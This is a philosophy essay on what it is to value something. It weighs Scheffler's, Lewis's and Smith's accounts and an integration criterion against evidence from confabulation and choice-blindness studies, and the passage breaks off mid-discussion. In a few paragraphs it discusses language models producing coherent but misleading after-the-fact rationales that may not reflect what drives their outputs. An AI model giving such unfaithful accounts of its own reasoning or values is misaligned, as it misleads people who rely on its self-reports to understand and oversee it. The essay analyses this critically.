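# Human confabulation and dissonance as a challenge to coherence criteria for valuing

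## What it is to value something

Philosophers use "valuing" to mean caring about something in a lasting way that shows in a person's judgments, feelings, reasoning and conduct. People value friendships, music, their health and their work. What it is to value something is a separate question from what is actually valuable, just as the nature of belief is a separate question from which beliefs are true. People can value something that doesn't deserve it, and a theory of valuing should account for these cases too.

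Some philosophers accept an integration criterion, on which an attitude counts as valuing only if it fits with the person's other attitudes, conduct and self-description. Psychological research on confabulation, cognitive dissonance and rationalization challenges this criterion. Confabulation is sincerely giving an ill-grounded, often false, explanation of one's own attitude or choice. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort that, according to many psychologists, people feel when their attitudes or conduct are inconsistent, and then try to reduce. Rationalization is constructing reasons for a choice or judgment after making it. If people do these things often, a strict version of the criterion may imply that they lack values they plainly seem to have. The criterion may also be too easy for language models to meet. These are the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, which developers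 train to continue text. A language model can produce a fluent and consistent account of its values whether or not those values influence what it does. How serious either problem is depends on what one takes valuing to be.

### Wanting, judging good and valuing

Ines and Ruth have been friends for twenty years, and Ines values the friendship. She rings Ruth most weeks, feels hurt when Ruth forgets her birthday, worries when Ruth is ill, and would turn down a good job abroad partly because of Ruth. The puzzle is which of these facts, if any, constitute her valuing the friendship.

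Ines also wants things, such as coffee with Ruth on Thursday. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nora desires tea, and she will typically make herself a cup, feel the urge until she has one, enjoy the thought of tea and find her mind returning to it. Wanting already involves acting, feeling and thinking, so valuing can't differ from it merely by involving all three. Duration seems a better way to distinguish them. Nora's desire ends with the tea, whereas Ines's friendship with Ruth is not something she gets and is then done with. The moral philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, finds "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting it to be sustained or preserved, which is not what people want for a cup of tea.

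But some desires last for years, and Eric Schwitzgebel (2024), in *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing*, doubts that wanting and valuing differ in kind. He compares the pair to bravery and courage, two words for largely overlapping patterns. "Valuing" sounds more long-term and closer to intellectual endorsement, so it is odd to speak of valuing eating the cake. His example is Ethan, a nineteen-year-old neighbor who had an expensive pickup truck and said he couldn't afford a four-year college. Schwitzgebel supposes that Ethan generally lived as if the truck mattered more than college. We could then say that Ethan wanted the truck more, valued it more, or thought it more important, and these descriptions would differ only subtly.

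Even if the boundary is soft, some cases fall clearly on either side. A craving that a person would be glad to lose is a want and a poor candidate for a value. We can also test whether someone values a thing for its own sake. Kubala (2017) observes in *Valuing and Believing Valuable* that when we value something only as a means, we would give it up without a sense of loss if we could get the same goods another way. If Ines kept in touch with Ruth only for the lifts to work, she could stop without a sense of loss once she had a bus pass.

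Judging a thing good is easier to distinguish from valuing it. Ines can think the friendship between two of her colleagues is good and still be unmoved when it ends. Kubala cites a similar case from the philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, in which someone judges the Icelandic sagas valuable without the emotional and motivational investment that valuing them requires. He adds an explanation that seems right. People have limited time and feeling, so they can value only so many things, but they can in principle judge any number of things to be good.

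### Scheffler's four conditions

Scheffler came to the subject through cases much like that of Ines. He told the interviewer Richard Marshall, in *death afterlife justice and value*, that he had been asking whether close personal relationships create special obligations, found himself making claims about what it is to value a relationship, and wanted to understand what he was claiming. His answer is that valuing is a "complex syndrome" of attitudes and dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way when certain conditions hold. In the case of the friendship, the syndrome has four elements:

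1. Ines believes that the friendship is valuable.
2. She is susceptible to a range of emotions about it, which vary with the circumstances: pleasure at a visit, worry at an illness, grief if the two of them fell out for good.
3. She experiences those emotions as merited. When Ruth forgets her birthday, Ines feels hurt and also feels that there is something to be hurt about.
4. She tends to treat facts about the friendship as reasons when she deliberates. Ruth's being in hospital counts, for Ines, in favor of canceling a weekend away.

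The requirement that the emotions seem merited is the least obvious of these. Kubala takes it to rule out at least conflicted feeling, as when someone at the opera is sad at the end of the third act and embarrassed by the sadness. Scheffler calls the reasons pro tanto, meaning that they carry some weight but other reasons can outweigh them, so Ines may keep her weekend away and still value the friendship.

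It is less clear how strictly to take the list. Scheffler writes in *The Afterlife* that valuing "normally involves" these elements. Kubala reads them as necessary conditions on valuing a thing for its own sake, and then argues that the belief is not necessary. Anyone who wants to use the list as a test has to choose between these readings, because they treat a person who lacks an element differently. She does not value the thing if the conditions are necessary, but she may be an unusual case of someone who does if they hold only normally.

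### A desire, a belief or a sentiment

Scheffler takes valuing to involve several states of mind, while other philosophers look for just one. In *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis (1999) defines values, roughly, as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. To avoid circularity, he needs an account of valuing that does not mention value. He identifies valuing with a second-order desire, which is a desire about one's own desires. As Jahn and Beck (2023) summarize it in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, a person values something if and only if she desires to desire it. Suppose Ines comes home exhausted and doesn't want to ring Ruth, but wishes she did. On Lewis's analysis, she still values ringing Ruth, because valuing it consists in that wish.

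Lewis's analysis handles addiction neatly. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, Joshua Knobe (2024) discusses the example of Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes that she did not. Many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self. Knobe then reverses the case, so that Sandra has a visceral aversion to heroin and wishes to lose the aversion so that she can fit in with her friends. Her second-order desire now opposes the aversion, yet people tend not to see the aversion as outside her true self. Knobe concludes that the original intuition depended on heroin being bad and not on Sandra's second-order desire. His argument is about the true self, which is not the same as valuing, so Lewis's analysis survives, though it loses some of its intuitive support.

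Scheffler objects that analyses of this type leave out emotional vulnerability, and the case of friendship shows why someone might agree. A lonely man whose doctor has recommended company could desire to desire a neighbor's friendship but feel nothing when the neighbor moved away. It would be strange to say that he had valued the friendship.

Michael Smith proposes that "valuing is believing valuable." To believe a thing valuable is to believe that one has normative reason to act in certain ways with regard to it, where a normative reason is a consideration that really does count in favor of acting. Explaining the belief in terms of reasons matters because Lewis had warned of a circle here too. Anyone who explains valuing as believing valuable must explain that belief without appealing to valuing.

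The harder problem is the gap between judging and caring that the sagas illustrate. Smith had already considered a version of it in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), a symposium with Lewis and Mark Johnston. There he quotes Michael Stocker on illness, apathy and despair, in which a person may see "all the good to be won or saved" but lack the will to pursue it. Smith responds that someone who judges an action desirable either has some motive to do it or is, to that extent, irrational. Stocker rejected the charge of irrationality. If Smith's idea is extended to valuing, a person who believes her friendship is valuable but can't bring herself to act on that belief still values it, though something has gone wrong in her.

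More recently, Rossi and co-authors have proposed that to value something is to have a sentiment toward it. Philosophers ordinarily use "sentiment" to mean a lasting emotional orientation, such as love or respect, as opposed to a passing episode of joy or anger. Rossi and co-authors object to accounts that identify valuing with desire, belief, care, or some mixture of these. On their view, there are as many ways of valuing as there are types of sentiment, whereas Scheffler's elements are the same whatever the object. Ines's affection for Ruth and her respect for an old teacher, for example, would be two different ways of valuing.

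### The surface account and the layer account

These disputes are mostly about which states or tendencies matter. Jahn and Beck argue that such disputes have obscured a more basic one over whether valuing is the pattern of tendencies or something underneath that produces it. Scheffler's word "involves" illustrates the ambiguity, since it could mean that his four elements make up valuing or that they typically accompany it.

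On what Jahn and Beck call the surface account, valuing something is nothing more than having the characteristic dispositions for valuing it to a sufficient degree. They understand dispositions through simple conditionals. Sugar is soluble because it dissolves if it is in water, and Ines has one of the relevant dispositions because she will probably drop what she is doing if Ruth rings in tears. The dispositions for valuing are behavioral, emotional and deliberative. A person with ordinary failings can still have them to a sufficient degree, but can fall short by having too few, by missing a whole class of them (all the emotional ones, say), or by having them so weakly that they seldom show. Surface theorists may disagree about where the threshold lies and whether valuing comes in degrees.

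Schwitzgebel's is the clearest example of this view. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, he argues that having any attitude, including valuing kindness over intelligence, is primarily a matter of matching its stereotypical profile closely enough. He writes in the 2024 piece that space aliens with a radically different cognitive architecture would have desires if and only if they matched the profile, and that their inner workings would matter only so far as they supported it.

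On the layer account, valuing something is a mental state that represents it as valuable. Many philosophers think of such a representation as a physical structure, usually in the brain, that has a content and takes part in the mind's computations. Smith is naturally read as treating the state as belief-like, and Lewis as treating it as desire-like. Layer theorists can agree that Ines will have all the usual dispositions, but they regard these as effects of her valuing, and so as evidence of it, in the way that a fever is evidence of an infection.

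For most people most of the time, it makes no difference which account is correct, so Jahn and Beck construct a case in which it does. Barak is a good partner to Abby. He works at resolving tensions, shares her joys and disappointments, and gives weight to her needs when he makes decisions. Then work wears him down, he loses touch with close friends, and his health declines. He begins to forget what Abby needs and responds less to what happens to her. When they talk about it, he tells her that he still values their partnership. Things get worse until he is severely depressed and has almost none of these dispositions left, yet if asked, he would still sincerely say that he values the partnership.

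Both theorists agree that Barak values the partnership in the good years, though the surface theorist thinks his dispositions settle the matter and the layer theorist thinks they are only good evidence. At the time of the conversation, the layer theorist will probably say that he values it, based on his word and several surviving dispositions. The surface theorist can't give a clear answer, because it is uncertain whether enough of the dispositions remain. During the depression, the surface theorist says that Barak no longer values the partnership, while the layer theorist can say that he does, based on what he sincerely asserts.

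One objection is that the depression only masks his dispositions, which would all return if a drug lifted it. Jahn and Beck reply that Barak has lost the disposition to give weight to a partner's needs, though he may have kept the disposition to give weight to them while not depressed. They think valuing requires the first, but admit that this is open to dispute. This is a real weakness in the example. Schwitzgebel says that the dispositions in his own account hold only other things being equal (he won't encourage his daughter to do her homework if the house is on fire), so a surface theorist could count depression as a similar interference and say that Barak keeps his value. Jahn and Beck answer that one can change the story so that Barak is broken by events and not clinically ill. That helps, but how much interference to excuse is still a matter of judgment.

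The layer theorist's verdict also has a weakness: it relies heavily on Barak's word. Jahn and Beck note that several philosophers accept a sincere "I believe that p" as sufficient evidence that the speaker believes it, and they suppose that a layer theorist may treat statements about valuing the same way. No one in this debate thinks the statement is itself the belief. But if people are often wrong about their own attitudes, their statements are poor evidence, and the layer theorist needs another way to identify the underlying attitudes.

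Philosophers of mind disagree about a parallel case of belief. A teacher readily says that boys and girls can be equally good at math, but she consistently overestimates her male students and has to force herself to appreciate the girls' skills. Schwitzgebel thinks she is in between believing and not believing what she says, because she has only some of the dispositions that the belief involves, and that there is no further fact to discover. His opponents say she has two conflicting representations, one accessible when she deliberates and speaks, the other guiding how she treats her students. If true, their account explains more, but it requires evidence of two cognitive systems. Other critics of the dispositional view of belief include Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*.

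Jahn and Beck do not choose between the two accounts of valuing. They think the choice depends largely on what we want the concept for. A layer theorist wants to explain behavior by what lies behind it. A surface theorist wants to know how people will act when it matters, and to discourage them from excusing themselves with fine words. Awkwardly, someone who adopts the surface account because she values honest self-examination might apply it to herself and discover that she only claims to value it.

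They also mention, and set aside, an account that would require both the representation and the dispositions. On that account, Barak would not count as valuing his partnership during the depression, so it would lack the attraction of the layer account, and they think it would also lose the practical advantages of the surface account. They see it as merely more demanding, but that may be an advantage to anyone worried about people or machines that talk well about values they do not have.

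## Integration as a test of valuing, and the two-sided objection

Anyone can say that they value something, so a theory of valuing needs a test beyond what people say. The integration criterion tests whether an apparent value fits with the rest of the person's mind and conduct. It is a way to exclude the many things people do, sometimes with strong feeling, that have little to do with what they value.

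A man has turned on the kitchen radio every morning for thirty years. When it breaks, he doesn't miss it, so the radio was only a habit. A woman jumps at the sight of a spider and thinks the reflex silly. A kleptomaniac steals under a compulsion that he wants to be rid of. These people have stable tendencies to act that either connect with nothing else in their minds or conflict with the rest. When Ines rings Ruth, by contrast, the call is connected to her hurt over the forgotten birthday, her worry when Ruth is ill and her reluctance to take the job abroad.

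Scheffler's four conditions would already exclude the radio, since the man has no feelings about it. Integration adds that a person's responses must suit one another. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, discusses parents who take pride in their children's achievements but feel only indifference or regret when the children are in danger. Piper thinks such parents do not value their children at all. They have one of the right emotions, but their responses taken together are not love. Piper is more lenient about conduct, holding that valuing naturally leads to action but that a failure to act need not show the valuing was inauthentic.

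### Where the idea comes from

Most philosophical work on integration concerns related subjects, chiefly autonomy, a person's capacity to govern her own actions. Much of it responds to Harry Frankfurt, whose early theory resembles Lewis's account of valuing. For Frankfurt, a person acts autonomously when she wants to be moved by the desire she acts on. Critics asked what gives this second-order desire its authority. A third-order desire could support it, but that desire would need support too, and stopping the series at any point seems arbitrary.

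Laura Ekstrom tries to avoid the regress by appealing to coherence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, she defines a preference as a desire that a person, on reflection, holds to be good. She defines the self as a character made up of the beliefs and preferences the person has endorsed in this way, together with the ability to reshape them. The person's true self is the part of that character whose elements cohere, and their coherence supplies the authority that critics found missing in Frankfurt's theory. Ekstrom's reasons for giving the coherent part this role readily apply to valuing. Attitudes that support one another tend to last, and people are readiest to defend them and can act on them without inner conflict.

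The radio habit conflicts with nothing, so it would pass a test that only ruled out conflict. Ekstrom's test also requires mutual support, and the habit fails because the man has never judged it good and nothing else in his character supports it.

Compulsion is harder to exclude. An addict who wants to be rid of the craving lacks coherence, but on a strict coherentist view, an addict who has no objection to the addiction still governs herself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out. One could likewise say that the contented addict values the drug, but this is harder to accept if an illness has reshaped the rest of her attitudes to match. *Affect, Autonomy, Authenticity, and the Assessment of Decision‐Making Capacity* (2026) discusses psychiatric disorders in which feelings drive people to severely self-destructive behavior, and refers to a problem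 of "tyrannical coherence."

Ekstrom returned to the subject in *Autonomy and Personal Integration* (2005), which begins from an idea shared by Frankfurt and his critic Gary Watson. They held that an action is less autonomous, and perhaps not autonomous at all, if it springs from an attitude that conflicts with other parts of the agent's psychology. A theory of valuing must likewise specify whether such a conflict means that the agent values something less or doesn't value it at all.

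In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) argue that praise and blame depend on the degree to which the beliefs and desires behind an action are integrated with the agent's whole personality. A well-integrated belief or desire must be deep and must not conflict with other deep ones. Their theory responds to cases like that of Huckleberry Finn, who befriends Jim, a runaway slave, while believing that a good boy would report him. According to Metapsychology's review of Arpaly's later book, *Unprincipled Virtue*, Huck regards his failure to turn Jim in as a moral failure, though most of us think he did something praiseworthy. Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgment, and Arpaly calls Huck's case inverse akrasia because he does right by acting against his.

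If Huck cares about Jim, as he surely seems to, he does so against what he himself says he ought to do. A philosopher who locates the self in reflective judgment would have to treat this concern as alien to Huck. For Arpaly and Schroeder, Huck's stated principles are only one part of him, and possibly a shallow one.

Valerie Tiberius comes closest to defining valuing in terms of integration. In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, she describes valuing as a coordinated pattern of emotions and motivations toward something that the person considers relevant to how her life goes. Someone who values being a parent plans time with her child, enjoys it, feels disappointed when she misses a ballet recital, and considers how she is doing as a parent when she asks how her life is going. Tiberius adds that motivations, emotions and judgments are sometimes "out of sync," and that only values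 "in their most complete sense" include all three.

For Tiberius, a discordant value is still a value, though a less satisfactory one. In an interview with the University of Minnesota Alumni Association, she calls values "appropriate" when they are harmonious and don't create or sustain inner conflict. A review of her book *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that such conflict can be interpreted in two ways. A person whose feelings conflict with her judgment about something may be ambivalent about it, or she may really value it even though her feelings don't match.

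### Strict, graded and normative versions

The criterion has at least three versions, each concerning a person's judgments, feelings, reasoning, conduct and self-description as they relate to a particular thing. On the most demanding version, a person values the thing only if all of these are in complete harmony, which none of these philosophers claims.

1. On the strict version, she values the thing only if all of these agree, so that none of them runs contrary to her caring about it.
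2. On the graded version, she values the thing only if enough of them agree. One can add that the more they agree, the more fully she values it.
3. On the normative version, she values the thing only if she treats conflict among them as something to repair. She doesn't have to succeed.

Helen says she cares about animals. She believes their suffering matters, cries at slaughterhouse footage, gives money to a shelter, and won't buy cosmetics from companies that test on rabbits. She also eats beef or chicken most evenings, and she seldom thinks about animals when she orders.

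By the strict criterion, what Helen eats is enough to show that she does not value the welfare of animals. This is hard to believe about someone who cries and pays. The criterion would also rule out most other cases of valuing, since almost everyone does something at odds with almost everything they care about. A defender might reply that Helen really values the welfare of pets and rabbits, not of animals in general. That removes most of the conflict, leaving only a self-description that is too broad. But if we may redescribe what a person values until the conflict disappears, the strict criterion will exclude hardly anyone.

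The graded criterion gives a more believable result, because Helen has the judgment, the feelings, and some of the reasoning and conduct. How believable it is depends on the weight given to each of these. Someone who thinks people reveal their values mainly when acting on them requires sacrifice may give a thousand dinners more weight than a donation. Jahn and Beck leave this question open when they require dispositions "to a sufficient degree." Two sensible people could therefore agree on the graded criterion and every fact about Helen, and still disagree about whether she values animals' welfare.

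The normative criterion depends on how Helen responds when a friend points out the conflict. She passes if it bothers her and she tries to eat less meat, even if she soon lapses, but fails if she shrugs it off. Philosophers have long applied a similar norm to belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives the example of someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't. Rationality requires this person to change something, but the requirement may not specify how.

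The normative criterion does not specify how a conflict should be repaired, which is a problem in Helen's case. She could repair hers by giving up beef, but also by persuading herself that cattle feel very little, which would shrink her concern to fit her diet. As it stands, the criterion does not distinguish between these two repairs.

An integration requirement may also demand that people resolve conflicts they have no need to resolve. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Edwina Barvosa-Carter sees ambivalence as unavoidable in much decision-making, especially for mixed-race people who have inherited conflicting values and traditions. Such a person might value both traditions deeply and decide to live with the conflict. A weaker requirement would accommodate her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a family of theories that define self-government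 as the capacity to evaluate one's motives in light of one's other beliefs and desires, and to adjust them accordingly. Someone can have that capacity and still decide, after thinking it over, to leave a conflict alone.

### The objection in two halves

The objection to the integration criterion has one half about people and one about machines. Its materials come from separate literatures, and no one seems to have put them together as a single argument about valuing. The human half runs as follows:

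1. A person values something only if her judgments, feelings, reasoning, conduct and self-description concerning it all fit together.
2. People often lack this fit, even with regard to things they seem to value.
3. So people often do not value what they seem to value.

The machine half involves what we can call a fluent rationalizer. This is anyone or anything that can produce a plausible and consistent rationale for whatever it has said or done:

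4. An agent's account of itself settles whether its attitudes fit together.
5. A fluent rationalizer gives a coherent account of itself, whatever actually produces its choices.
6. So a fluent rationalizer passes the integration test.

The human half of the objection tries to reduce the criterion to absurdity, so it succeeds only if its conclusion is absurd. Some philosophers might accept that conclusion. A surface theorist, for instance, could say that many of us value less than we suppose. But saying this of Helen, Huck and nearly everyone else would give up the ordinary concept of valuing that the criterion was introduced to clarify. The human half also depends on the strict version of the criterion, because on the graded version the same lapses may show only that people value things imperfectly.

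The machine half of the objection, as stated, doesn't show that a fluent rationalizer has values. The criterion makes integration a requirement for valuing, and meeting one requirement may not be enough, just as being old enough to drive isn't enough to have a license. The critic needs the further premise that integration is sufficient for valuing, which a defender of the criterion can reject. The critic can reasonably reply that a requirement every fluent rationalizer meets is useless in the cases where we most want one.

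*Black Box Deployed* (2025), which is about how to assess language models as moral agents, comes nearest to the machine half of the objection. It notes that these models often construct their explanations after the decision. Anyone who takes such an explanation for the moral reasoning that caused the decision may credit the model with understanding and intentions it lacks. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) likewise describes models' rationales as potentially coherent but misleading, partly because a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without information about how that process worked. Neither work is about what it takes to value something, so applying their claims to valuing goes beyond what they argue.

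### Causal integration and verbal coherence

Each half of the objection concerns a different kind of fit, and an agent can have either kind without the other. Verbal coherence is agreement among the things an agent says about its values, reasons and conduct. Causal integration exists when a stated value helps to produce the agent's judgments, feelings and choices.

Suppose Helen says candidly, "I care about animals, and I eat them, and I have no excuse." Her twin, who has the same diet, says that she cares about animals and eats meat only from farms that treat them well. In fact, the twin buys whatever is cheapest and has never looked at a label. The twin's account is more coherent, because Helen's description of her conduct fits poorly with her stated values. A test of verbal coherence would therefore rank the twin above Helen, and Helen could improve her score by inventing an excuse. Yet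 Helen has more causal integration if her concern at least keeps her from buying certain cosmetics, while the twin's concern affects nothing she does.

The premise that people often lack fit is most plausible if fit means causal integration, because much of the evidence for it concerns people whose explanations do not match what produced their choices. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes brain-damaged patients who explain their behavior sincerely, confidently and falsely, and it cites classic work by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson as showing that healthy people routinely do something similar. These explanations are usually coherent, so someone who confabulates a good reason for her choice has not failed a test of verbal coherence, and may even have passed it because she confabulated.

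If fit means verbal coherence, the human half of the objection keeps some of its support. Candid people like Helen will still fail, as will people who contradict themselves from one week to the next. But confabulation is no evidence of such failures, which should be less common than failures of causal integration because people are good at finding reasons for what they do.

The machine half of the objection has the opposite problem. If fit means verbal coherence, an agent's account of itself settles the matter almost trivially, and a fluent rationalizer passes, but if fit means causal integration, the account settles very little. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) observes that explanations can differ from the underlying process in people as well as in language models, but warns against treating the two as alike. This does not show that models lack causal integration. A model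 that rationalizes fluently might also have stable tendencies that its statements about its values describe correctly, though its fluency would not show that it did.

So no single meaning of "fit" gives both halves of the objection their full strength. A critic who uses one meaning in the premises about people and another in the premises about machines is equivocating.

A critic could instead read the premise about self-description as a claim about evidence. We learn what other people value partly by listening to them, and we may know little about a chatbot beyond what it writes. A coherent account may then persuade us that causal integration is present when it is not. This is a serious practical worry, but it concerns mistakes in applying the criterion and does not show that a fluent rationalizer meets it.

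The objection can also be put as a dilemma, since a test of causal integration risks excluding people and a test of verbal coherence risks admitting anything that talks well. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* describes a similar problem for theories that explain autonomy by rational self-appraisal, in which minimal requirements face fatal counterexamples and more robust ones exclude people who intuitively are autonomous. It proposes tracing autonomous action to the motive of care instead of looking for a procedure of reflection. A theory of valuing can't easily borrow this solution, because caring is most of what it has to explain. Appealing to care may also reintroduce integration. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, describes caring as combining individual emotions "into a complex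 structure."

The two sides of the dilemma are not equally threatening. Few people who want to distinguish valuing from habit and compulsion would settle for verbal coherence once they had compared Helen with her twin. Researchers studying belief in language models take a similar view of coherence. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that a model's internal state should meet four conditions before we treat it as belief-like. It should be coherent, accurate, readable in the same way across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. They warn against relying on any one condition. Zare (2026) reports in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that one of their reasons is that too many structures other than belief are coherent.

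Zare applies a similar standard to values. A value-like disposition should influence perception, planning and action even when superficial details change, persist when no one is there to approve, and interact coherently with the agent's other commitments. Reliable self-report is "neither necessary nor sufficient." A defender of the integration criterion could adopt most of this. Coherence would remain part of the test, but only among tendencies that affect what the agent does, so the twin's story about farms would not count in her favor. The criterion would then be much harder for a fluent rationalizer to meet. It might also be harder for people, depending on how often their stated values and reasons have little to do with what motivates them.

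## Confabulation: giving reasons that were not the reasons

Doctors first used the word "confabulation" for a symptom of memory disorders. The neuropsychologist Morris Moscovitch described a 61-year-old man with a damaged memory who had been married for more than thirty years and had four grown children. The man said he had been married for about four months. When challenged about the age of his children, he explained that they were adopted. He believed this, though it was false, and it made his first answer seem possible.

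Research on split-brain patients extended the idea of confabulation from lost memories to reasons for acting. To control severe epilepsy, surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibers between the two halves of these patients' brains, so experimenters could show a picture to only one half. In the best-known case, from the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left half of a patient's brain, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. When they asked him to point to related pictures, he pointed to a chicken with one hand and a shovel with the other. The half of his brain that controlled speech had no information about the snow, and he explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

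Gazzaniga hypothesized that an "interpreter" in the left frontal cortex tries to make sense of things, "even for the wrong reasons," in NEJM Clinician's words, and he thinks healthy people have one too. In an example quoted by Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, Gazzaniga jumps back before he is conscious of seeing a snake, and later says that he jumped because he saw one. He concludes that listening to people explain their actions is often a waste of time. That conclusion is far too hasty because, as Sandis points out, the jump is a reflex, so there may have been no reason for Gazzaniga to get wrong, and a decision such as turning down a job is not much like a reflex. The split-brain case shows that a person can give a fluent, sincere reason without any access to the real cause, but it can't show how often people with intact brains do this.

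Psychologists' experiments on ordinary people involve three different errors. Suppose Ines says that she turned down the job abroad because of Ruth. She could be wrong about what she chose, if in fact she let the offer lapse. She could be wrong about what caused the choice, if she stayed because she was afraid of moving. Or she could be wrong about what she values, if she doesn't much care about Ruth. She could also be wrong about the cause but right about the value, since she might love Ruth dearly and still have stayed out of fear.

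### The stockings

In a study that Nisbett and Wilson published in 1977, interviewers posing as consumer researchers had 52 passers-by say which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality and why. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. They cited features such as the knit, the weave and the sheerness, and nobody volunteered that position had mattered. When the interviewers asked whether it might have, virtually everyone denied it.

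Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people through the smell of the garments. They guessed that people were following a shopper's habit of holding off on the first items they see.

The shoppers knew which pair they had picked, but they seem to have been wrong about why they picked it. Nothing in the study suggests that they were also wrong about what they value. A woman who says she picked a pair for its sheerness may well care about sheerness and choose accordingly whenever stockings differ. Here they didn't differ, so her values could not determine which pair she picked, and something trivial did. This doesn't show that her values seldom affect what she buys.

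Another of their experiments avoids this problem because its participants responded to a real difference. Students watched one of two versions of an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one version and rigid and distrustful in the other. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, yet most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group also said that these features had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike of him had made the features irritating. Even so, they were right that they disliked him, and probably right that they value warmth in a teacher.

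Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged limits to their evidence. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions turned out to be no better than their subjects' reports. They allowed that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also allowed that a factor like position might be necessary for a response without being sufficient, in which case people could be right that something else mattered more. And they did not claim that people can never report their mental processes accurately.

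Later critics have questioned whether the study tests introspection. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that researchers have confused the process of deciding, which a person might be able to observe in herself, with the psychological causes of that process, which she might not. It also argues that they have confused introspection with reasoning and with looking back on a decision. This criticism helps defend introspection more than it helps defend the integration criterion. If a stated value is supposed to help produce a person's choices, the causes of those choices matter whether or not she can observe them.

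### Swapped photographs

Another limitation of the stockings study is that it reveals a pattern only in the group. Some people would have picked the right-most pair anyway, so we can't tell which of the 52 were wrong about themselves. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify such individuals.

Experimenters showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 percent) at the time. Even after generous questioning at the end, the total was no more than 26 percent. It made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. People who could take as long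 as they liked to choose noticed more often, but even those who also saw dissimilar faces caught no more than 27 percent of the swaps as they happened. Before revealing the trick, the experimenters described such an experiment to the people who had noticed nothing, and 84 percent said they would have spotted the switch.

Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. People who missed the swap usually defended a choice they hadn't made. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen the blonde. Others described the face they had originally chosen, saying for instance that they had picked a solemn woman because she smiled. Many answers, such as that she had a nice face, could have been about either woman. Independent raters found explanations of swapped choices as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real ones. In *How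 Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson et al. (2006) compared the two groups of explanations again, by counting words and with a statistical method for comparing meanings, and found very few differences.

A true explanation of a choice and an invented one can sound the same, so we can't recognize a confabulation by how it sounds. This is a serious problem for any test of valuing that relies on verbal coherence. Johansson and colleagues mention a "radical reading" of their results, in which explanations of real choices are confabulated too, but we can't infer from the similarity how many ordinary explanations are false.

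In an earlier computer version with men's faces, participants missed most of the swaps even though eye tracking confirmed that they looked at the pictures both before and after choosing. They detected 37 percent, more than in the card version. *Magic on the Menu* also remarks that the trick works better with a live experimenter than on a screen. Perhaps people trust someone who hands them a photograph, or are reluctant to accuse him of a mistake. However, McLaughlin and Somerville, in *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making* (2013), cite work finding that many people miss the swap even when researchers take attention, engagement with the task and social effects into account.

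Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that researchers have replicated choice blindness in a variety of domains, though many questions about it remain open. Johansson's dissertation, *Choice Blindness* (2006), includes an experiment in which supermarket shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, and were then given the other to sample without being told. They detected no more than a third of the switches. Researchers have since tried similar swaps on language models.

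Some people may notice more than they say. When Johansson and colleagues asked at the end of the experiment whether anything had seemed odd, the answers revealed only one further detection. More participants identified swapped photographs after the researchers had explained the trick, but they may have either half noticed at the time or guessed with hindsight. The remark about the smile is better evidence that something of the original choice survived, since it fits only the face the participant had picked. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017) describes an "unconscious detection of self-deception," because people who accepted swapped political answers were still less confident in them than in their real ones. If that interpretation is right, the original attitude still had some effect while the person was arguing against it.

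In the photograph study, unlike the stockings study, people appear to be wrong about what they chose. A participant who never chose the dark-haired woman can't have chosen her for her dark hair. It is much less clear that anyone was wrong about what they value. Preferring one stranger's face to another for a few seconds is not caring about something in a lasting way. A participant could correctly say that she likes dark hair even though she had just picked a blonde for some other feature.

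### Swapped moral and political answers

Moral opinions are closer to values. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey and used a magic trick to alter it. According to Corbyn, in *People Can Be Tricked into Reversing Their Opinions on Morality*, 160 volunteers rated their agreement with twelve statements about either general moral principles or current issues in the news. The trick then reversed two of the statements but left the ratings unchanged, so someone who had strongly agreed with a statement now appeared to have strongly agreed with its opposite. The experimenter then asked the volunteers to explain some of their answers.

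Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals, and many argued well for the view they had just rejected. *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* (Keeling, 2018) quotes two people who had agreed that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent. Shown the opposite answer, one of them said that innocents should never be hurt and that people should always find another way.

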